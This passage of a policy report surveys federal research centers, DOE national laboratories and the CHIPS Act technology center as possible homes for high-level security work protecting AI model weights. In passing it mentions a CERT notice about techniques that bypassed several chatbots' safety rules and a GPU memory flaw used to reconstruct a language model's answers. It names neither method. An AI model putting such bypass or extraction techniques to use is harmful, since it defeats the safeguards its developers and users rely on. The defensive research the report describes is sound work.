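- make sure the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work
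- set cost controls and define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from other contractors'
- get the approval of the head of the agency

The old rules required three notices over 90 days, so the rewrite reduces paperwork but not waiting time. The expertise requirement could be harder to meet. An agency with few specialists in chip security would have to hire or borrow some before it could sponsor a center on the subject.

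Under a separate law, the Pentagon, the military departments, Homeland Security and NASA must also send Congress a report on the purpose of any center created since June 1986, then wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations to run it. The law does not list Commerce or Energy.

The sponsor and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement. It sets out the center's purpose, what happens to its assets and debts if the relationship ends, and how it may use any money left over. It must also state whether the center can accept work from anyone else, including organizations outside the federal government. An AI company could pay for a particular test if the agreement allowed it.

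An agreement lasts at most five years. The sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time, with no limit on renewals, but must conduct a comprehensive review each time. The review covers whether the agency still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and how well the center has kept its objectivity, technical knowledge and ability to respond quickly. The head of the agency decides whether to renew. A sponsor that withdraws must offer other agencies using the center a chance to take over, and if none does, the center must close.

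A center gets access to government employees, facilities and data, and to sensitive and proprietary data from suppliers. In return, it may not use this access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts, except a contract to operate an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies when the private sector cannot supply what they need.

The ban on bidding does not cover a center's parent organization, so a nonprofit or university that runs a center can compete for other federal work through its other units. A company sharing a chip design would need to trust the separation between the center and those units. The regulation also gives the center no power to demand anything from a company. The center's access to supplier data probably helps most with companies that already sell to the government, and an AI developer would still want its own agreement on what the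 center may see and keep.

Centers must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which are outside interests that could bias a center's advice or give it an unfair advantage. According to Bradley's memorandum, the rewrite does not yet include a pending government-wide rule on such conflicts, which later policy will address. An FFRDC must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. This is a sensible protection for taxpayers, but it could worry an AI company if the sponsor were also the company's customer or regulator.

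The interim text sets no limit on a center's size, but Congress has capped defense centers through annual spending laws, sometimes in staff-years of technical work and sometimes in dollars spent on technical staff. A new AI security task at a defense center might therefore displace other work even if the Pentagon had money for it. A center sponsored by the Commerce Department would not face the defense ceiling.

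A proposed change to Part 16 of the FAR could matter more than the revisions to Part 35. ExecutiveGov reports that it would make fixed-price contracts the default and require extra justification and approval for other types. A fixed price rarely suits research because nobody knows in advance how much work it will take. The official Part 35 therefore treats cost-reimbursement contracts as usually appropriate for research.

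### Three kinds of center

Study and analysis centers, one of the government's three kinds of FFRDC, mainly produce advice. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs three FFRDCs, produced the review of public-private partnerships by Peña and colleagues. They interviewed 54 microelectronics experts and prepared eight case studies. DARPA requested the study, but the work went through a National Science Foundation contract, an example of one agency using a center that another sponsors.

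Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify a complicated system and make parts from different contractors work together. The Aerospace Corporation does this for military space programs. Research and development laboratories run experiments and build prototypes, as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory does for the Pentagon. Sixteen of the 17 Department of Energy national laboratories are also FFRDCs.

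SL5 requires all three kinds of work. A study center could examine which vetting methods catch recruited insiders, and systems engineers could work out how shielded racks, network limits and guards fit together in one building. Trying to extract secrets from an accelerator requires a laboratory. A sponsor that chose a center for its reputation in cybersecurity, without checking which kind of work it does, could get excellent guidance from a center that lacks the equipment to open chips.

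### The NIST cybersecurity center

NIST set up the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in 2012 with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County. To support the center, NIST created the first FFRDC devoted to cybersecurity. In 2014 NIST chose MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs FFRDCs for other agencies, to operate it. NIST directs the projects and MITRE supplies much of the engineering staff.

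A project begins with a security problem that many organizations share. NIST publishes a description, collects comments and invites technology companies to take part. The companies sign a CRADA and contribute products and engineers at their own expense. The combined team builds a working system, called a reference design, in a laboratory in Rockville, Maryland, then publishes a guide detailed enough for other organizations to copy it. Competing vendors often work on the same project, partly because customers get to see their products working in a government laboratory.

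One of these guides, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), covers how a buyer can check that the parts in a new computer are genuine and that nobody altered them on the way from the factory, which AI data centers also need to do. In the center's design, the manufacturer signs a record of the components it installed, and the buyer's software compares the delivered machine with that record. Dell, HP, Intel and the NSA took part. Rival companies and an intelligence agency can evidently work together on hardware security through this center, at least when they intend to publish the result.

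The center can also be slow. Its guide to "zero trust" networks, which check every request for access, including those from inside the network, appeared in June 2025 after about four years of work with 24 companies. The team built 19 useful example systems, but an AI company may replace its accelerators more than once in four years.

In December 2025 the center released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is for a very wide range of organizations, and a company trying to stop a top-priority state operation would need much more. NIST's agenda for the July 2026 workshop lists no speakers from MITRE, but this is weak evidence about who is doing the work, especially since MITRE staff often support NIST's projects without being named.

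MITRE lost federal work in 2025 and announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia that spring. In April it also warned that funding was about to expire for CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a standard number. MITRE runs CVE through a different FFRDC, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. The government extended the contract at the last moment, initially for 11 months. A long-term sponsoring agreement evidently does not protect every program under it. The FAR requires sponsors to maintain "reasonable continuity" in their support, but only to the extent that it fits the agency's needs.

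### The Software Engineering Institute

Carnegie Mellon University has run the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research and development laboratory, for the Pentagon since 1984. The SEI's best-known security operation is the CERT Coordination Center, which DARPA helped create in 1988 after the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet.

Researchers who find software or hardware flaws can report them privately to the coordination center. SEI's staff assess each report, work out which companies' products have the flaw, and contact those companies. They normally allow 45 days for a fix before they publish the flaw. In the meantime, the affected companies can discuss the problem in confidence with SEI and each other. A company would be reluctant to describe an unfixed weakness to a competitor, and a security firm might use the information to win customers, but SEI has no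 commercial reason to exploit it.

LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, is a good example. On the affected chips, one program could read data that another had left in the chip's local memory. The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers when it ran on the same chip. The flaw affected products from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, so no single manufacturer could have managed the response. CERT's staff coordinated it over several months. Their established process already covered AI hardware, so they did not need to create a new kind of institution.

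SEI added a team for AI security incidents in 2023. In April 2025 the coordination center published a notice about two techniques that bypassed the safety rules of chatbots from several competing developers. Such a notice helps companies compare their exposure, but it concerns chatbot output rather than the theft of model weights. The chip flaw is much more relevant to preventing that theft.

This method works less well at SL5 because it normally ends in publication. Publishing works when the manufacturer can issue a fix, but a physical weakness in an accelerator may remain until the next generation of chips. The NSA is also unlikely to contribute an attack method it still uses if it expects the method to be published 45 days later. SEI could handle such cases under other rules, since it also does restricted work for the Pentagon, but companies would need to know from the start which rules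 applied.

SEI has had cuts too. Carnegie Mellon announced about 75 layoffs there in 2025, around a tenth of the institute's staff, as federal research priorities changed. An agency that gave SEI a large new task would probably have to pay for new specialists rather than rely on spare capacity.

### A new task or a new center

The government could apply this model to AI infrastructure by giving an existing center a new task or by establishing a center devoted entirely to AI security.

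Giving an existing center a new task is easier than creating a center. Another agency can contract directly with a center if the sponsor permits it, so the Pentagon or an intelligence agency could pay for work at NIST's center without becoming its sponsor. All the work has to fit the center's purpose, scope or special competence. A reference design for an AI data center fits easily within a cybersecurity mission, and coordinating reports of accelerator flaws is close to what SEI already does. A program of physical attacks on chips is harder to fit into either. A sponsor that changes a center's basic purpose has to follow nearly all the steps for creating a new center.

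In December 2025, NIST built on its existing relationship with MITRE by announcing $20 million for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Neither focuses mainly on model weights, but the decision suggests that the government can expand an existing partnership when it wants results soon. The SL5 Task Force could take the same route for the research partnerships it plans with federal agencies.

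The argument for a new center is that SL5 would always be its main work. Its sponsor could choose a building suitable for physical testing, hire chip specialists and write an agreement that specifies what happens to AI companies' data. An existing center has other clients and habits, and its managers may treat AI security as one more line of work. The drawback of a new center is that it takes longer to set up. NIST took about 17 months to go from its first notice about the cybersecurity FFRDC, in April 2013, to selecting MITRE in September 2014. A new organization then has to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire.

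Starting with an existing center seems better than creating a new one. The FAR favors this approach, because a sponsor must verify that current sources cannot do the job before it creates another center. A narrow first project, such as a reference design for one weight enclave, would give the sponsor evidence of whether an existing center can do the work. If the center could not get the necessary chips, people or company data, the agency would know what a new one had to do differently. A struggling pilot could continue for years because closing it would be embarrassing, so the sponsor should decide in advance what would count as failure.

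### Designs without products

The most common complaint about FFRDCs is that they advise and prototype but do not make products, partly because a center may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorizes it. This is a serious problem for AI security. NIST's center usually assembles products that companies already sell, but nobody sells an accelerator that meets SL5. A reference design can describe one, but Nvidia does not have to follow it.

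Much of what is still missing for SL5 is knowledge. Nobody knows how much shielding an AI rack needs, or whether restricting the order of a chip's operations would work with real training jobs. A center could answer both questions without a factory. The FAR's definition of development includes design engineering, prototyping and engineering tests, so a center can take a device as far as a working model and leave production to a company. Staying out of production also protects the center's main advantage. If it sold tamper-resistant hardware, chip designers would have the same reason to keep secrets from it as from any other rival.

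This answers the objection for tests and small devices, which a supplier could copy from a prototype. It works less well for the accelerator itself, where only the chip designer can make the change, and only before tapeout. A center working on accelerators would therefore need to involve the designer's engineers while the next chip was still in design. The sponsor might have to offer something in return, such as a promise to buy the more secure chips for the government's own data centers.

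## The Department of Energy national laboratories

Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories are also FFRDCs, but they have much more physical infrastructure than NIST's cybersecurity center or the Software Engineering Institute. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design and maintain US nuclear weapons, have armed guards, buildings for classified work, supercomputers and thousands of scientists and engineers with security clearances. Any other organization that wanted to test AI hardware against a state-level attack would first have to assemble most of this.

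Some of the laboratories' experience is unusually relevant to securing AI hardware. In the early 1960s Sandia developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorized people from arming a nuclear weapon. The designers had to assume that a thief might already have the weapon, along with tools and time to work on it. Designers of tamper-resistant AI accelerators have to plan for much the same threat. Sandia also runs a factory for the specialized chips in nuclear weapons, so it employs people who make secure hardware as well as people who try to defeat it.

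The laboratories can also influence commercial chips while they are still being designed. Under PathForward, which began in 2017, the department paid six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, $258 million for research on faster supercomputers, and the companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the total cost. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced two more machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). The laboratory is designing them with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Los Alamos expected an early server with Nvidia's new processor that summer for evaluation. These projects are about performance, but the same engineers could discuss tamper protection. Nvidia has more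 reason to listen to a laboratory that buys its machines than to a center that only publishes designs, though government orders are now a small part of its business.

Nobody outside the government can count the attacks that the laboratories have stopped, so their record on secrecy is hard to judge fairly. The best-known failures involved insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 1999, investigators found that a Los Alamos scientist had copied weapons simulation codes from a classified system onto portable tapes, although the government never showed that he passed them to anyone. In 2006, police on a drug raid found classified Los Alamos documents in a trailer. The laboratories responded to such incidents partly by moving classified work to computers without disks or usable ports, so that users have nothing to copy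 files onto. The SL5 draft's weight enclaves follow similar logic. The laboratories' defenses are imperfect, but they have dealt with this kind of theft for 80 years.

### The management-and-operating contract

The department runs nearly all its laboratories through management-and-operating contracts. Under such a contract, a private organization operates a research or production site that the government owns or controls. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the Army.

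The government owns the buildings and equipment and, with a few exceptions, the land. The contractor hires the staff and manages the work. At Los Alamos, the contractor is Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. When a new contractor takes over, most employees keep their jobs, so a research group can continue under new management.

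The department reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee, part of which usually depends on an annual performance review, so the government bears nearly all the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it also covers its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. A contractor that performs badly can lose some of its fee, pay a fine or lose the contract. After the 2006 drug raid, for example, the department proposed fining the University of California $3 million. But losing a contract is less drastic than it sounds, since the university has belonged to every team that has run Los Alamos since 1943.

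None of this would compensate an AI company if someone stole its weights from a laboratory. The nuclear indemnity does not apply, and the department's standard research agreements disclaim warranties. A company could try to negotiate better terms, but for many experiments it would be easier not to use the real weights. A file of random numbers of the same size would be enough to test whether a network cap works or a rack leaks signals.

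### Three ways in for a company

The first route is a CRADA. The company pays its own costs, and the laboratory's share has to come from one of the department's programs or from the company. For SL5 research, either a department program must have a budget for AI security or the company must pay for the laboratory's staff too. The contractor signs the CRADA, but the department must approve it, which can add months. The parties can negotiate ownership of the results within limits. The best-known example is a 1990s partnership in which Intel and other chipmakers paid three laboratories to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography, now the most advanced way of printing chips.

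The second route is a Strategic Partnership Project, in which a company normally pays the full cost of the work in advance. A chip designer could pay Sandia to attack a new accelerator and report what it found. The department allows such projects only if they do not interfere with the laboratory's own mission or compete directly with American businesses. Ordinary penetration testing would probably fail the second condition because many firms sell it, but opening a chip with a weapons laboratory's methods should meet it. Because the customer chooses what to test, it will likely choose the protections it already plans to sell. A designer has little commercial reason to pay for proof that its product fails against an attacker most of its customers never expect to face.

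The third route is user facilities, which are expensive instruments and supercomputers that outside researchers can apply to use. Time is generally free for research that the users will publish, while companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Argonne's X-ray source near Chicago, for instance, can image the wiring inside a finished chip, which could help investigators look for changes someone made at the factory. Oak Ridge's Lux supercomputer opened to scientific users with more than 4,000 AMD accelerators, and half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is an hour's use of one server) are for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Researchers could use a machine of that size to measure how much a security feature slows a realistic training job, but they would need another place to test attacks that have to stay secret.

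### The nuclear-risk classifier

The laboratories' existing AI partnerships cover very different activities, and only one of the well-known ones is clearly joint security research. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that in April 2024, NNSA experts began testing in a top secret environment whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the classifier on August 21, 2025, the day Anthropic announced it.

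The partners had to build the tool without revealing weapons secrets to Anthropic or users' conversations to the NNSA. By Anthropic's account, NNSA experts wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that they could share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts based on examples from the NNSA. They ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them and suggested changes. The partners then repeated the cycle.

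In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so this test is weak evidence about false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it mistakenly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons, which had become more common because of events in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

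Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers the project security theater. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarizes her argument that a model can only be as good as its training data, so Claude cannot reveal nuclear secrets if its training data contained none. This is a reasonable challenge to how much danger the classifier prevents, although a model might also help a weapons builder by combining public information. It is a weaker objection to the method.

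The method could be useful for SL5. A laboratory could give a chip designer a list of weaknesses to eliminate, without explaining the classified attack behind each one, and then test the next version of the chip. But finding a physical flaw in a chip usually takes more detail than labeling a conversation, and the list might reveal what US intelligence can do. The classifier itself prevents users from misusing a model but does not stop a thief from copying the weights.

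It is unclear whether the joint work was still going on in late 2026. In February, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The General Services Administration canceled a government-wide purchasing agreement, and *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, lists national laboratories among the agreement's users.

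Anthropic's relations with the government have partly recovered since. A new purchasing agreement announced on October 27 covers all three branches of the federal government, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. By then, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic can run the finished classifier without the government, but it would need the NNSA's experts to check any major revision against classified knowledge.

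### OpenAI models at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help deploy them. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By August 28, OpenAI's o3 model was running on that network, and its planned uses included studies of aging plutonium and safeguards against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

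This is mainly the use of AI for other research. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes another example, Livermore's decision in July 2025 to offer Claude to its whole laboratory of about 10,000 people. The Venado agreement is more informative about security because OpenAI let one of its most valuable models run on a classified computer that the government controls. At least one leading developer evidently trusts a national laboratory with a finished model. Neither laboratory announcement mentions experiments on how to protect the weights.

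The arrangement was probably still running in late 2026. Venado is a long-term shared machine for the three weapons laboratories, and OpenAI has since pledged more resources to the department's research. Los Alamos may well have replaced o3 with a newer model by then.

Amazon Web Services has gone further in building classified infrastructure. On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, developed with Amazon, for information classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the materials for them. The NNSA describes the system as the first cloud approved to handle such data across the whole organization. It connects laboratories and factories that previously had more trouble sharing tools. This system, too, serves the government's own work, but Amazon's engineers are gaining direct experience running a modern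 cloud under weapons-secrecy rules.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers, data and AI models into one platform for scientific research, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It also directs the energy secretary to "establish mechanisms for agency collaboration with external partners" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission spurs new government industry partnership model*).

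On December 18, 2025, 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate without committing either side to a project. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the signatories. Some signatories already had projects with the department and others had only expressed interest, although a White House official called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". Anthropic wrote of "potential future arrangements", most of which involved scientists using Claude. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers to use its models.

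The Department of Energy (2026) created a more permanent body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, in February 2026. Its tasks include finding partners, promoting funding opportunities and "executing agreements", according to the launch announcement quoted in the University of Washington's *Energy Department launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). By July 22 it had brought together all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) said partners had committed more than $800 million in money, computing, access to models and expert help.

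*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) put the government's own spending on the mission at $5 billion in July. In October, the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies, according to *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Google and Anthropic $150 million each. These figures are not directly comparable with a research budget, because a credit for a company's own product costs the company less than its face value.

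Genesis was still running in late 2026, with 297 projects in its first year. It mostly applies AI to science. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The three projects AMD has named for Lux are to design fusion plants, develop new materials and forecast river conditions. All of them need secure computers, but none studies how to keep a hostile state from stealing a model.

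The program could still make that research easier to organize. Companies and laboratories can now sign agreements through a standing body, and AMD has already paid part of the cost of Lux under what Oak Ridge calls a co-investment model. Laboratory staff are also involved in discussions of AI data center security. The agenda for NIST's July workshop includes a department official's update on the Genesis platform and a talk by Oak Ridge's Noah Pavuk on securing AI services on scientific supercomputers. An SL5 project inside Genesis would need only a small fraction of the Genesis budget, but it would have to compete with projects that promise scientific discoveries, which are easier to publicize than failed attacks.

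### Data centers on laboratory land

The department is also offering federal land to data center developers. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites, and in July it chose four for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Private developers would lease the land, pay for construction and in many cases build power plants too. The department's target was to have data centers operating by the end of 2027.

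A developer that leases land near a weapons site gets a place to build and perhaps an easier path to electricity, but the lease does not extend the site's guards or classified networks to the developer. The government could attach conditions to the lease, such as shielding, background checks or access for laboratory testers, and these would be cheapest to include before construction starts. Without such conditions, the result would be an ordinary commercial data center.

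### Nevo's pilots and government-owned facility

Nevo proposes a much closer partnership, in three stages. The first is a feasibility study, in which the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would examine whether any existing government or commercial building could be converted to SL5, write detailed construction requirements, and work out the legal authority and operating model for a new site.

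Next, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would build or fund the small pilot facilities for running models. The pilots would serve as test beds and do real work for government clients. They would also be available as "emergency" secure facilities if a company discovered how dangerous a model was only after training it. This may be their most valuable function, because the company could not wait years for a new building.

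The last stage is a full-scale SL5 facility. One of the two departments would lead construction with private companies. The Pentagon would be responsible for physical security and the intelligence agencies for counterintelligence, while AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies would help with the design. The government would own the site, and a public-private partnership like those at the national laboratories would operate it. Only vetted people who needed to be there could enter. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate the wider security program over two to three years, but argues that agencies could usefully start on individual parts before then.

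The order of the stages makes sense because a pilot costs far less than the full facility. RAND later concluded that proven technology is enough for a sealed facility running finished models, which makes the second stage look more achievable. The laboratories are natural hosts because they already have guards, classified networks and people who can test the security of what is built by attacking it.

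The third stage raises problems that the laboratory model does not solve. A management-and-operating contract is for a site devoted wholly or mainly to the sponsoring agency's own programs. A test facility easily fits that description, but a data center where rival companies train commercial models might not. The feasibility study would have to determine whether such a data center requires a new law. Choosing an operator is also difficult. Battelle and the universities do not compete with AI companies, but they have never run a commercial AI training site. The companies with that experience are mostly the prospective tenants or their rivals.

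Companies would also have to trust the government as owner. If Anthropic's main training site had been a federal facility in February 2026, its dispute with the Pentagon could have threatened its ability to develop models, not just its government sales, which CoinGape reports are less than 1 percent of its revenue. A contract could guarantee tenants continued access, but companies would reasonably doubt that it would survive a serious conflict with the president. This is a strong argument for keeping the first government-owned facilities small and using them for research, government work and emergencies, so that companies could use them without depending on them.

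### Fast-changing systems

Laboratory security developed around systems that change slowly and serve a limited group of users. Weapons codes, for example, can stay in use for decades. Researchers at an AI developer, by contrast, may change their training software many times a day and try each change on thousands of chips. Requiring a security review for every change would greatly slow the research, and people would look for ways around the rules.

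The largest AI training clusters are several times bigger than Livermore's El Capitan, but the laboratory still has experience operating a very large machine. El Capitan, which runs classified weapons simulations, has more than 40,000 accelerators and became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024.

The difference in pace is more serious. Seven months after signing its agreement with OpenAI, Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. OpenAI had released o3 to the public four months before the announcement, and a successor, GPT-5, three weeks before it. Much of the delay probably came from moving the whole computer to a classified network, which the laboratory had to do only once. Still, a developer could not work productively if its own secure site were always one model behind.

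Work at a laboratory can also stop suddenly. In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos halted nearly all work there after two classified disks seemed to be missing, and some activities did not resume until the following year. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. An AI company might lose its lead over competitors during such a pause, though a weapons program that plans in decades can survive one.

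Livermore's programmers reduce the problem by writing much of their supporting software on open systems, including Spack, a widely used tool for installing scientific programs, and then carrying copies onto classified machines. An AI developer could similarly do much of its programming outside the most secure area and send in only the code that has to access the weights. The SL5 draft's separate enclaves allow for this. Experiments on a model during training remain a problem because they access the weights constantly, so the code that needs the most protection may also be the code that changes most often.

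None of this is a good reason to keep the laboratories out of SL5 research. An accelerator on a test bench at Sandia changes only when a new generation of chips arrives, and a shielded rack changes even less often. The objection applies to running a developer's whole training program under laboratory rules, which nobody has tried. A pilot could provide some evidence if its operators installed a new model or a major software change every week and recorded how long each approval took. If approvals still took several months, the full-scale facility would be useful for storing and running finished models but poorly suited to developing new ones.

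## The CHIPS Act research center: an independent operator and its replacement

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $11 billion for semiconductor research, on top of $39 billion for factories and equipment. Commerce set aside most of the research money for the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a public-private research consortium that US law requires the department to establish. Under President Biden, the department arranged for a new nonprofit called Natcast to operate the center with federal money. Under President Trump, it declared that arrangement illegal in August 2025 and put its own staff in charge.

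An SL5 research body would need much of what the NSTC was supposed to have, including several years of public funding, members that compete with each other, and laboratories that no member controls. Its founders would also have to decide whether to put it inside or outside the government.

### The case for each design

Chip research can take a decade or more, while federal budgets change every year and a new president can abruptly change a department's priorities. An independent operator is supposed to keep working despite these changes. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) draws on anonymous interviews with five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it from federal agencies. Some named Belgium's IMEC as an inspiration. IMEC began in 1984 with only government money but now relies mainly on industry. Natcast's planners hoped it would become self-supporting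 too, because they thought the CHIPS Act's five-year program was too short to secure American leadership in chips.

The case for an agency-run center is that public officials can be held accountable for how the money is spent. Congress gave the $11 billion to Commerce, so lawmakers can question the commerce secretary about it, and voters can replace the president who appointed him. They have much less control over a private board. An agency can also stop funding a project that is going badly and spend the money on something better. In a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) argued that Congress had intended the department itself to carry out the law.

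A former Commerce official told Zhang that the government could either spend the money and let industry continue the work or build an institution to last for decades, and that there might be no right or wrong answer.

### How Commerce created Natcast

The law describes what the center must do, but not who should operate it. It calls for a "public private-sector consortium" that includes companies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. The consortium has to conduct research and build prototypes, set up a fund to invest in start-ups, and help train semiconductor workers.

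In April 2023, Commerce announced its plan for an outside operator in a white paper that accompanied NIST's *CHIPS for America Outlines Vision for the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2023). The next day it invited nominations for a committee to choose the operator's first board, and in June it named the committee's five members. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group for US chipmakers, welcomed the appointments.

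The most detailed account of what happened next is in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for other agencies. Commerce gave the future trustees a 249-page guidebook, partly written by outside lawyers at Commerce's expense, with a certificate of incorporation ready to file, model bylaws and more than a dozen internal policies. Commerce described these in the guidebook as "recommendations only", but added that it could not pay the organization's start-up expenses until the organization legally existed. The trustees incorporated it in Delaware on October 19, 2023, as SemiUS, with bylaws close to Commerce's model, and later renamed it Natcast.

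The new nonprofit signed an initial agreement with Commerce within weeks. NIST (2023) listed the nonprofit's first tasks as hiring a chief executive, designing a membership structure and setting a timetable for research.

Natcast was less independent than the white paper suggested. The Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center* created a steering committee with seven votes. Commerce had three, and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had one each. The seventh vote belonged to a private-sector member who needed the commerce secretary's approval. Natcast's chief executive sat on the committee without a vote. The committee could change the membership categories that Natcast proposed, and Natcast had to brief it before any new funding order above $25 million. A former trustee told Zhang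 that Commerce could also veto any of Natcast's programs.

### The planned facilities

Natcast was mainly going to build shared facilities that most universities and small companies could not afford. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, describes three of them:

- a laboratory in Albany, New York, for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, with an award of $825 million to the nonprofit that owns the site
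- a prototyping plant in Arizona, where members could turn laboratory research into working devices
- a design center in California, with secure cloud services for members

Only the Albany laboratory had opened, with a ceremony on July 14, 2025, according to Natcast's *2025 NSTC Symposium* (2025). Commerce canceled Natcast's funding six weeks later.

Daniel Goetzel, who spent more than a year planning the investment fund, describes the other main programs in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School. The fund was to invest about $500 million in semiconductor start-ups. A "design enablement gateway" would have given universities and small companies cheaper access to chip-design software, which is very expensive to license separately. Natcast also planned to combine small manufacturing orders from several designers so that each could get test chips without paying for a full production run.

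Natcast's *National Semiconductor Technology Center Surpasses 100-Member Milestone* (2025) announced that more than 100 members had joined by February 2025. GAO puts the eventual total at 200. These numbers probably overstate how much companies wanted to join. Goetzel writes that TSMC, Micron and others had to join as a condition of their federal factory subsidies. The Office of Legal Counsel describes a weaker condition, under which some recipients had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to participate. A similar condition in the leases for data centers on federal land could bring developers into a shared testing program.

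### The January 2025 agreement

On January 16, 2025, four days before Biden left office, Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast. Official statements value the arrangement at either $6.3 billion or $7.4 billion. NIST's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* announced up to $6.3 billion for operating the center and mentioned a separate $1.1 billion award for advanced packaging, the techniques for connecting several chips in one device, at the Arizona site. The $7.4 billion figure combines the two. Both amounts were upper limits, and Natcast had drawn down only $50 million by the time of the Justice Department's opinion.

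The agreement was meant to protect this money from a change of administration. According to Lutnick, Commerce had to pay Natcast in advance, both annually and when it reached certain milestones. The agreement also left out the usual "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end a contract without showing that the other side did anything wrong, so Commerce could terminate only for particular reasons and by following set procedures. Natcast's supporters could reasonably see these terms as the only way to make a ten-year promise credible. Lutnick called them an attempt to tie future administrations' hands.

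Even before the cancellation, Natcast still needed approvals from Commerce, and people involved told Zhang that the department's new leaders withheld them from the start of the Trump administration. This held up the research agenda, new awards, the investment fund and the three facilities. An SL5 research body with guaranteed funding could stall in the same way if officials had to approve each project.

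### The Justice Department's opinion

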